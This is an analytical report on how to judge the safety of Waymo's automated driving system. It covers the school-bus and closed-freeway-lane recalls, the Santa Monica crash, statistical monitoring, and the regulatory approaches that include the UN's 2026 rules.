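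Waymo traced the fault to an interaction between two parts of its software. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the change.

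| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First case that Waymo later linked to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to change the software outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board reviews the issue, including how often human drivers pass school buses, and decides on a safety recall |
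| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the repair worked |

The Austin school district documented 19 violations between the start of the school year and late November, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault. Its count is lower partly because it includes only citations that it traced to the fault.

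According to School Bus Fleet, five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, which took until 17 November. That delay cannot explain a twentieth violation, which the district said came after the repair, as reported in CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

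The district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said he believed the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect.

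The incident on 12 January happened at 7:55 a.m., within the hours that the district had wanted free of Waymo's cars. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

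In this case the car drove on because a person made a mistake and the system let one wrong answer override a correct decision to stop, not because of a wrong prediction about the bus. A developer can repair the fault named in a recall and still see the same violation for another reason.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened its query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the repair date. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

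Neither statement shows whether the repair worked. The first known case came only eight weeks before the end of the update, and the query came almost a year after the update. If there had been 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the roughly 36 school weeks that followed, 60% would have happened after the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. The real totals are not public because NHTSA's filing marks them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

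Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. A violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it and someone follows it up. The first case Waymo linked to the fault led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Why the injury rate hardly changes

Waymo's published comparison counts crashes, so it does not include a car that illegally passes a bus without touching anyone. Even if some of these violations injured children, the average would barely change. If Waymo's cars made 1,000 illegal passes and one injured a child, the number of injury crashes up to June 2026 would rise from 183 to 184, against 1,024 expected for human drivers, and the reduction would still be 82%.

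A serious injury would also have little effect on the average. Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. If a car also seriously injured a child leaving a school bus, the reduction would fall from 95% to 93%. A supporter of positive risk balance can reply that the total should work this way, since one child's injury should not outweigh 54 prevented crashes. But preventing those crashes did not depend on the school bus fault, so Waymo could have removed it and kept nearly all of the benefit.

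The fair comparison is therefore between the fleet with the fault and the same fleet with a repair or a temporary restriction. A repair that makes the car wait for the bus adds a few seconds of delay, so both standards require it. The standards can differ on what the company should do while it prepares the repair.

Suppose Waymo's cars drove 50,000 miles a week in Austin during the hours when the district asked for a halt. If human drivers took over those miles, and Waymo's average figures applied there, a halt would cause about 0.16 additional injury crashes a week. The district had recorded about 1.4 violations a week. If every injury counts equally, the halt would prevent more harm than it caused only if more than about one in nine violations injured someone, which is very unlikely.

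If an injury to a child from a known fault counts ten times as much as another injury, even one injury per 90 violations would cancel the benefit of the better average. A person who thinks no company may knowingly expose children to such a fault would not do this calculation. Waymo has accepted a temporary restriction in another case, when it limited freeway driving in 2026 while it investigated problems at construction zones, according to a recall report to NHTSA.

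### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica. It was travelling at 17 mph before it braked. The NTSB found that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of a school. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

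Waymo says its car hit the girl at less than half the speed an attentive human driver would have, so the crash would count in the car's favour if safety were judged by total harm. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA instead asks whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

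Scanlon and colleagues distinguish conflict avoidance from collision avoidance. Conflict avoidance means driving so that an emergency does not arise, for example by slowing down where parked cars block the view. Collision avoidance means braking or swerving once an emergency has arisen. Waymo's NIEON model tests only collision avoidance, but Koopman's objection, which Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* also discusses, concerns conflict avoidance.

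If the car had been going 15 mph instead of 17 when the girl appeared at the same distance, and had braked equally hard, it would have stopped just before reaching her. Braking equally hard over the same distance removes the same amount from the square of the speed. The car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, which removed 17² − 6² = 253, and stopping from 15 mph requires removing only 15² = 225. At the legal limit of 25 mph, the car would have hit her at 19 mph or more.

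The car was therefore driving more cautiously than the law required there, but two miles an hour too fast to avoid her. This does not prove that it was careless, because a driver choosing a speed does not know where a child will appear.

### Facts that could narrow the disagreement

The most important missing number for the school buses is how often Waymo's cars encounter one. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked the company for this figure for every vehicle, along with the software version involved in each incident. With the dates of those encounters, analysts could calculate violations per 1,000 stopped buses before and after the repair. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

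Cameras on school buses could show how often human drivers pass stopped buses at the same stops, provided that someone also counts the drivers who stop. Comparing that rate with the autonomous cars' rate would test Peña's claim directly. Investigators would also need to record each car's speed, its distance from the nearest child and the cause of the mistake. Ten slow passes after all the children have boarded are less dangerous than one pass beside a child who is still crossing.

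In Santa Monica, researchers could measure how fast people drive past that school at drop-off time and how they react to a queue of stopped cars. Waymo (2026) has also introduced a newer model, ReD, which can simulate how a competent driver anticipates danger as well as how they respond to it. If researchers started the simulation several seconds before the girl appeared, the model could set the approach speed itself. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so people outside the company could try this.

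Better measurements would still not settle what counts as "careful". Most drivers might pass that school at 20 mph, and that might still be too fast. Any model of a careful driver needs a setting for how much delay to accept in order to reduce a small risk to a child who may not be there. Data can show how much delay and how many injuries result from each setting, but parents, passengers and the company may reasonably choose different ones.

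## Whether evidence outlasts updates and new places: from offline tests to field monitoring

Waymo changed its software many times and expanded into new cities and onto freeways while its cars covered 271.3 million driverless miles. One view is that those miles form a single record, because one company has been improving one system step by step. The opposite view is that each release is a new driver and starts with no record.

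Neither restarting the mileage count with each software release nor pooling miles across all releases works if applied strictly. Based on the totals Waymo published for December and June, its cars drove at least 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. If the count restarted with each release, a version would need about four weeks without a serious crash to show that it beats Waymo's human baseline for such crashes. It would need about a year and a half without a death to show a death rate below the US average, and newer software would replace it long before then. But pooling all the miles hides changes such as the release of August 2025, after which Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses.

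Insurers have to decide whether earlier evidence still applies, because they must set a price for a new city before any car has driven there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, calls each software release "a discontinuous change in the insured risk" and proposes a way to keep part of the old record.

### How much of an old record to keep

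A simple method is to count each old mile as a fraction of a new one. Suppose a software version has driven three million freeway miles without entering a closed lane. By the rule of three, its true rate is very likely below one entry per million miles. Engineers then update the software and decide to count each old mile as a fifth of a new one. The three million miles now count as 0.6 million, and the upper limit rises to five entries per million. The new version has to drive another 2.4 million miles without an entry before the developer can repeat the old claim.

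Nobody can calculate the right fraction, though, and it should differ from claim to claim. A change to the route planner gives little reason to doubt the brakes. But engineers can't always tell what a change will affect, as the school-bus fault showed.

Developers should not discount old failures in the same way. If the previous version drove into a closed lane, they should assume the new one will too until it passes a test of the same situation.

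Jang's method comes from insurance. It blends a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

Blended rate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, where Z = m / (m + K)

Here m is the city's mileage. K is large when crash counts within a city fluctuate a lot, and small when cities truly differ. Jang applied the formula to 648 crashes that Waymo reported between June 2025 and April 2026. These crashes include minor incidents, so the rates, in crashes per million miles, are far higher than Waymo's injury rates.

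| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate | Weight (Z) | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles. A city would need that many miles before its own record counted for half of its estimate, and none of the four cities reached that total in the period.

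For a city with no record, Jang uses a more elaborate model that gives the most weight to cities that resemble it in road layout, population, land use and human drivers' crashes. The model predicts between 0.1 and 8.3 crashes per million miles for Boston, which resembles San Francisco, and between 0.05 and 11.3 for Miami. An insurer can work with such a range by charging for the uncertainty, but a city official can learn almost nothing from it about whether the cars will be safe in Miami.

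Similarity between cities may also be a poor guide to their crash rates. Phoenix and Austin are the most alike of the four cities on Jang's scale, at 0.91 out of 1, yet Austin's crash rate is three and a half times Phoenix's. Part of that gap probably comes from an error in the mileage. Jang divided Waymo's recent miles among the cities by each city's share of its total miles to date, which gives too few to a city where service is new. By the same figures, Austin's cars had covered about 10.8 million miles by the end of 2025, nearly all in that year. Even at a steady pace, they would have driven more than nine million miles in the study period. That would lower Austin's rate to about 8, still far above Phoenix's.

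Jang checked the model by leaving out each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Treating all the cities as a single pool gave by far the worst predictions, which is evidence against assuming that a safety record applies unchanged in a new city. But borrowing information mainly from similar cities worked no better than borrowing equally from all of them. Four cities are too few to settle the question, and Jang's simulations suggest about twelve would be needed.

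The data are even less informative about software. The crash reports use only three version labels for a period that includes both the release that caused the school-bus fault and the one Waymo issued to fix it.

### From an offline test to wider service

Since an old record transfers only in part, developers have to collect new evidence for each version. They usually do this in steps that expose the public to risk gradually. Companies name and order the steps differently, but a typical sequence looks like this:

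| Step | Input | Gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Recorded sensor data with labels, including past failures | Each component meets its targets, and nothing that used to work has broken | A candidate version |
| Replay and simulation | Logs of real encounters and constructed scenarios | The candidate meets its targets in every group of scenarios | A list of weak points to check with a real car |
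| Track | Staged encounters with cones, vehicles and mannequins | The real car behaves as the simulator predicted | Evidence about sensors and brakes, and corrections to the simulator |
| Supervised road | Public roads, with a trained driver at the wheel | No intervention points to a dangerous fault that remains open | Logs of interventions and surprises |
| Limited driverless service | A few cars on restricted roads, at restricted hours or speeds | Safety indicators stay within their limits for a stated distance | The first evidence without a driver |
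| Wider service | More cars, roads and cities | The indicators hold in each new place, as well as in total | Field events, which go back to the offline test |

Waymo followed the later steps when it moved onto freeways. Its cars first drove there with a safety driver, and in 2024 it began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for its own employees, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

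Waymo's record on city streets offered limited support for that launch, because its published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, said at the time that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity can differ there. With the half-second delay and the braking assumed for the simple checker, a car at 65 mph needs about 85 metres to stop, twice as far as at 45 mph.

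The last row of the table leads back to the first. When a car does something dangerous in service, the developer should proceed roughly as follows:

1. Staff save the sensor data and restrict the service if the same thing could happen again.
2. Engineers replay the recording to find the cause.
3. They turn the event into an offline test, and add variations with different cone spacing, lighting and traffic.
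4. The repaired version has to pass these tests and all the older ones, and then go through the later steps again.
5. The new tests stay in the library for every future version.

The variations matter most. Without them, engineers may produce software that recognises one particular closure on one particular night.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

In regression testing, engineers rerun old tests on new software and look for any that it used to pass and now fails. A total score can hide these new failures. Suppose the old version fails 100 tests in a library of 13,000 and the new one fails 80. If the old version passed 20 of those 80, the update has fixed 40 failures and introduced 20. One of the new failures might be that the car no longer waits for a school bus. Some will be due to chance, since simulator results vary between runs, so engineers have to repeat the tests before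 they attribute the failures to the update.

Regression tests cover only situations that are already in the library. Shadow mode exposes the new software to new situations without letting it hurt anyone. The software runs on the car's computer and receives live sensor data while a human or the current version drives. The car logs the new software's plans but does not carry them out.

Suppose a trained driver passes a line of cones on a freeway at night. If the shadow software proposes a path between two of the cones, the engineers find a fault without endangering a road worker. If the current software drives instead and makes the same mistake, the two paths match and the log contains nothing unusual. A human driver is therefore more useful than the current software for finding faults that an update has left in place.

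Shadow mode is still an open-loop test. Staff can see from the log that the new version would have steered between the cones, but not whether it would have detected its mistake a second later and stopped. Shadow mode also produces many harmless disagreements. If two versions differ noticeably once every 100 miles and the fleet drives 100,000 miles a day, staff have 1,000 cases a day to sort.

### How soon an indicator can show a problem

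Once cars are in service, the developer monitors the safety performance indicators in the safety case. Each indicator ties one claim to a measured quantity and a threshold. For example, if the claim is that cars enter closed freeway lanes no more than once per million freeway miles, the indicator is the number of entries over a set distance.

The alarm threshold has to allow for chance. A fleet that exactly meets this limit will have two or more entries in about 26% of its million-mile periods, so an alarm at two would often be false. The table uses the Poisson distribution to find thresholds that a fleet at the limit would reach less than 5% of the time, and gives the chance that a fleet with three times the permitted rate sets off the alarm.

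| Freeway miles | Entries that set off the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at the limit | Chance of an alarm at three times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 2% | 35% |
| 2 million | 6 | 2% | 55% |
| 3 million | 7 | 3% | 79% |
| 5.3 million | 10 | 4% | 95% |

A fleet therefore needs to drive about three million miles to have a good chance of detecting a tripled rate, and more than five million to be nearly sure of it. A hundred cars that each drive 150 freeway miles a day would cover three million miles in 200 days, while 2,000 cars would take ten. The larger fleet would find the problem sooner only because the seven entries would happen sooner.

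Waiting for seven cars to drive among road workers to get a statistical result puts those workers in serious danger. Developers can also track milder, more frequent events, for example by measuring how late the car recognises cones or how often remote staff have to redirect it. They can decide in advance to restrict the service after a single serious event, whatever the rate.

The calculation also assumes that entries are independent, which is doubtful for cars running the same software. If one car misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. Counting the closures where at least one car went wrong is statistically sounder, although each additional car still puts workers at risk.

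### When conditions change and the software does not

A system's failure rate can rise even when its software has not been updated, which engineers call drift. This can happen, for example, when road crews start a large programme of night work, winter brings low sun and wet lenses, or a camera ages. The evidence was sound when the developer collected it, but it no longer represents the conditions the cars operate in.

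A long good record can hide drift. Suppose a fleet enters closed lanes ten times over 20 million freeway miles, then six times over the next two million. Its overall rate is 0.73 entries per million miles, below the limit of one, but its recent rate is three times the limit. Developers therefore have to calculate indicators over recent periods and for each city separately. They can also compare current camera recordings with the test data, for example by the share of trips that pass roadworks, and collect new tests when the two differ.

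When drift or a new condition causes trouble, the quickest response is to narrow the ODD. For flooding, a weather limit works only if the forecast and the map show where the water will be. After a Waymo car without passengers drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy. NHTSA records that all affected cars had this update by 20 April 2026. In May, Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

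### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Freeway construction zones tested Waymo's whole process in 2026, from field reports to repair and renewed service. The table is based on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for events up to June, and on press accounts of filings and orders after that.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
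| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins to review the events and restricts freeway driving until new measures are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the cars and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
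| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more cases of cars in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo changes its operating conditions to reduce exposure to freeway closures |
| 9 November | Three more cases |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles, with no software repair yet |

Two years earlier, in April 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco pulled into a coned-off area on a ramp to Highway 101, and five others ended up in the closure with it. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that the only other route was the freeway, which the cars were not yet using without a human driver. This was a different problem, since the first car stopped out of traffic instead of driving on at speed, but it already showed that several cars can follow one another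 into the same closure.

Waymo attributed the May entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second problem could occur even with perfect perception. If a planner penalises staying near a slow truck heavily and crossing a line of cones only lightly, it may choose the closed lane. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police.

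The June repair dealt with both causes. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote staff do more if a car entered one. The first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms, and the cars were returning to the freeways eight days later.

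Waymo could hardly have shown through ordinary driving during the 37-day pause that the repair worked. If the old software had entered a closed lane once every 500,000 freeway miles, Waymo would have needed 1.5 million miles without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the new rate was lower. A hundred supervised cars, each driving 300 miles a day, would have taken 50 days to cover that distance. The decision to resume must therefore have rested largely on constructed tests and on the argument that the repair addressed the causes.

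### What the process caught and what it missed

In spring, Waymo's committee met the day after the five Phoenix entries of 19 April and the day after the seven Bay Area entries, and both times it restricted freeway driving without waiting for a crash. A developer that relied on crash rates would have had nothing to act on in the autumn either, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

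But each response failed to prevent the next group of entries. The April measures concerned closed ramps, and in May the cars drove between cones from the adjacent lane. Cars with the June repair, or later software, entered closed lanes again in October. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the last three entries came three days after Waymo had changed its operating conditions to keep cars away from closures. Like the weather limits, that change depends on staff knowing where the hazards are. A complete halt to freeway driving does not require them to know where the closures are.

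The autumn response was also slower. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which gives the fullest account of the November filings, counts eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dates the entry of three cars near Burlingame to 5 November. If those three are among the eight, the other five were spread over about five weeks. A committee that responds to several cars in one night could easily miss incidents that accumulate this slowly, but an indicator with a fixed threshold should catch them.

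Eight entries would clearly breach the invented limit of one per million miles if the cars had driven fewer than about four million freeway miles in those five weeks. The published accounts don't include the freeway mileage, so outsiders can't do this test.

They also can't tell why the problem returned. The June repair may never have covered these closures, or a later release may have undone part of it. Conditions may also have changed, since Waymo expanded its service area in August, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes, and the November recall includes sixth-generation cars, which the June recall did not.

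Waymo could distinguish these explanations by replaying the eleven autumn events on the software from June and on the software that was running at the time. If only the later version enters the closed lanes, regression testing failed. If both do, the repair was incomplete, and the tests before the return to service did not include enough kinds of closure. If neither does, the replay is suspect. The comparison is harder for sixth-generation cars because the June software may not accept their sensor data.

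The California DMV stopped Waymo's freeway service in the state, and Waymo then suspended it in its other markets. The agency called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. It also cited a separate incident on 6 November, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Software could handle every cone correctly and still fail in that situation.

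### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other 19 November recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies reports that on 8 May 2026 an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer for a moment. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

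The car recognized the hand signal correctly but then stopped acting on it. A benchmark that scores hand signals image by image would have counted the recognition as a success. A test has to continue after the officer disappears from view to expose the fault. Uber's car in Tempe also discarded its earlier observations.

Waymo began to update the cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. It deployed a repair for closed-lane entries within six weeks of those in May, but the entries recurred. No repeat of the hand-signal fault has appeared in the press accounts since the update, but only two or three weeks have passed, so this is weak evidence that the update worked.

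The number of recalls is a poor indicator of safety, because a recall can come before or after the repair. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes an earlier recall, over cars that hit gates and chains at low speed at least seven times between 2022 and 2024. Waymo had updated every affected car by late December 2024 but didn't file the recall until the following May. Checking whether a repair worked therefore requires the date and software version of each incident, not the date of the recall.

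### Before the cars return to the freeway

At the end of November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were still off all US freeways but continued to run on city streets. The company was working on the software for closed lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that 4,488 vehicles were recalled. Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with "trained autonomous specialists" at the wheel (SlashGear, *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*).

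The California DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The DMV did not specify a required rate in the statement CBS News reported. One possible test is to send supervised cars past 300 separate closures. If no car tried to enter, the true rate would very likely be below one attempted entry per 100 closures.

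The 300-closure test may be far too lenient. If Waymo's cars passed 200 closures a night from 1 October to 9 November, they would have passed 8,000 over those 40 days and entered 11, or about one in 730. Software with that fault rate would complete the 300-closure test without an entry about two times in three. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the supervised cars would have to pass 30,000 closures without entering any.

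Waymo can test its software better by choosing harder closures than the ones its cars meet on the road. It has recordings of at least 24 entries into closures from 2026, all of which the software at the time failed to handle correctly. Engineers can vary the cones, traffic and light in each one, and recreate the worst on a test track. The results would show whether the new software still makes the mistakes that led to the ban, but they would not give a failure rate.

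## Who should check the evidence

The California DMV could ban Waymo from the state's freeways because a driverless car needs the agency's permit. NHTSA, the federal regulator, issues no such permits. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA acts later if it finds a violation or a defect. In the European Union and Japan, a public authority approves each type of vehicle before companies can sell it, a system known as type approval.

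Both systems are older than driverless cars and suit parts that anyone can measure, such as brakes and headlights. A safety case is harder to check because it depends on judgement and on data that the developer holds.

### The case for self-certification

Supporters of self-certification cite speed, expertise and liability. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles in the US, told NHTSA that long reviews would delay technology that improves safety. Suppose a developer releases new software every six weeks and a reviewer needs three months for each version. By the time the reviewer approves one, two newer versions are waiting, and either could fix a dangerous fault.

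The Alliance also says that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth set out in the new United Nations rules. The developer's own engineers know the system best. Under self-certification, the manufacturer is fully responsible for compliance, but it is unclear who would be responsible for a fault that an independent reviewer missed.

The argument from expertise is weaker than it seems, because the Alliance would have NHTSA audit the documents instead of approving them before release, and an auditor needs much the same knowledge as an approver. The argument from liability also has a weakness. Liability deters carelessness only if injured people can find out what the company knew, but the Alliance also wants to stop companies' internal safety analyses from being used as admissions in court.

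Speed is the strongest of the three arguments, but it applies mainly to repairs and small updates. Each system has only one first release without a driver, and delaying it by a few months does much less harm.

### The case for approval before release

Supporters of independent approval argue that a company that has spent billions and announced a launch date has a conflict of interest, so it should not be the only judge of whether its evidence is sufficient. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

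A developer can also mislead readers with true statements by choosing which results to disclose. Suppose its cars are no safer than human drivers, and it makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of looking favourable by luck. The chance that at least one looks favourable is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developer publishes only the favourable results, readers cannot tell that it left out the others, but a reviewer who sees all 20 comparisons can.

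This problem remains after approval if the reviewer sees only what the developer provides. When the US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing employees did much of the work on the agency's behalf. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two 737 MAX crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killed 346 people.

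Both sides accept that an independent view can strengthen a safety case, but they disagree about whether someone whose employer profits from the release can be independent enough. The Alliance wants to allow reviewers who work for the manufacturer in a separate part of the organisation. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to direct the evaluation or to require independent experts.

### What the new UN rules require

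On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two versions of the same rules, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 can also serve countries that rely on self-certification. Both have four main requirements:

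- **A safety management system.** The manufacturer must have procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the ADS, including risks from suppliers. Auditors check these procedures.
- **Credible tests.** The manufacturer must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that its test environments give trustworthy results. The January 2026 draft even asked about the qualifications of the staff who run the simulations.
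- **A safety case.** The manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft also called for an independent review and allowed authorities to run tests of their own.
- **In-service monitoring and reporting.** The manufacturer must notify authorities promptly of critical events, follow up with reports on them, and report periodically on wider trends. The car must store data on the operation of the ADS.

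According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with strict pass or fail limits. This allows very different designs, but the assessment then depends heavily on the skill of the people who read the documents.

An audit of a management system can also check only documents. Under Regulation No. 185, the authority or a technical service it appoints must verify that the company's safety policy covers matters such as principles, organisational structure and safety culture, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In July 2026, drafters of the accompanying guidance considered deleting a sentence that expected companies to develop competence through structured training. Under the new wording, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the check covers only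 whether the company has training plans and maintains them. Such a check would not show that the engineers know how to find a dangerous fault.

Consumer Reports and the Alliance both object that "competent and careful" cannot be measured as it stands. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed answer in which each manufacturer explains how it applies the phrase and no method counts as better than another. A developer could then choose a model of a careful driver that is easy to match, so the reviewer would need to check for this.

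### One set of rules, two legal effects

The two versions differ mainly in what happens after adoption. All rows of the table except the last follow Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Examples of countries | EU members, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
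| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | A template that each country may adopt in its own law |
| Who reviews the safety case | The type-approval authority | An assessor that the country designates |
| Use of an approval abroad | Other countries that apply the regulation recognise it | None under the treaty |

Mutual recognition spares a manufacturer from repeating the same review in every country, but a poor review in one country can then put cars on the roads of many others. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also bind countries that merely accept an approval, and the British representative answered that they bind only the authority that grants it.

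By the end of November 2026, neither text had changed what a company must do. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. According to the notice, the regulation is adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is about 30 January 2027. Connected Automated Driving reported in July that the rules would take effect in about a month, which does not fit this procedure.

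GTR No. 26 needs no such waiting period, but it has no force in a country until that country adopts it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members are expected to start a process to adopt all or part of a GTR. A country that decides it cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing.

### The proposals of October 2026

Government experts met in Sydney from 6 to 9 October 2026 to plan the next phase of work on the rules. The papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs include these proposals:

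- The European Commission wants emergency plans for failures that affect a whole fleet, measurable criteria for the events companies must report, and a direct link from problems in service to a review of the approval. It also wants manufacturers' duties separated from those of fleet operators.
- Britain wants the text corrected. It found requirements that no assessment provision covers, and a definition of "critical occurrence" that contradicts itself. It also suggests considering what a car must do when the remote help it expects does not arrive.
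- Japan wants the group to examine "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's mistake or find its cause.
- Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety council want stricter rules for cars that hand control back to a person. If the person is not ready when the time runs out, the system would have to end the handover and, if it had started the handover itself, bring the car to a safer state.

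The Commission's proposals would help most with the problems in Waymo's record. A fixed criterion could have involved regulators before the autumn's closed-lane incidents accumulated, and a link to the approval would mean that a failed repair automatically had a consequence.

The Commission also wants indicators that give a warning before anyone gets hurt. It tested several on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead had the best reported score, 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This means the indicator would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms would still be false. The indicator also doesn't measure the risk from a car that smoothly passes a school bus.

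The new drafting group first meets in The Hague in December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

### Federal rules in the United States

No federal safety standard covered the ADS itself in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA can still investigate a dangerous ADS as a defect, as it did in the school bus case, but usually only after something has gone wrong on the road.

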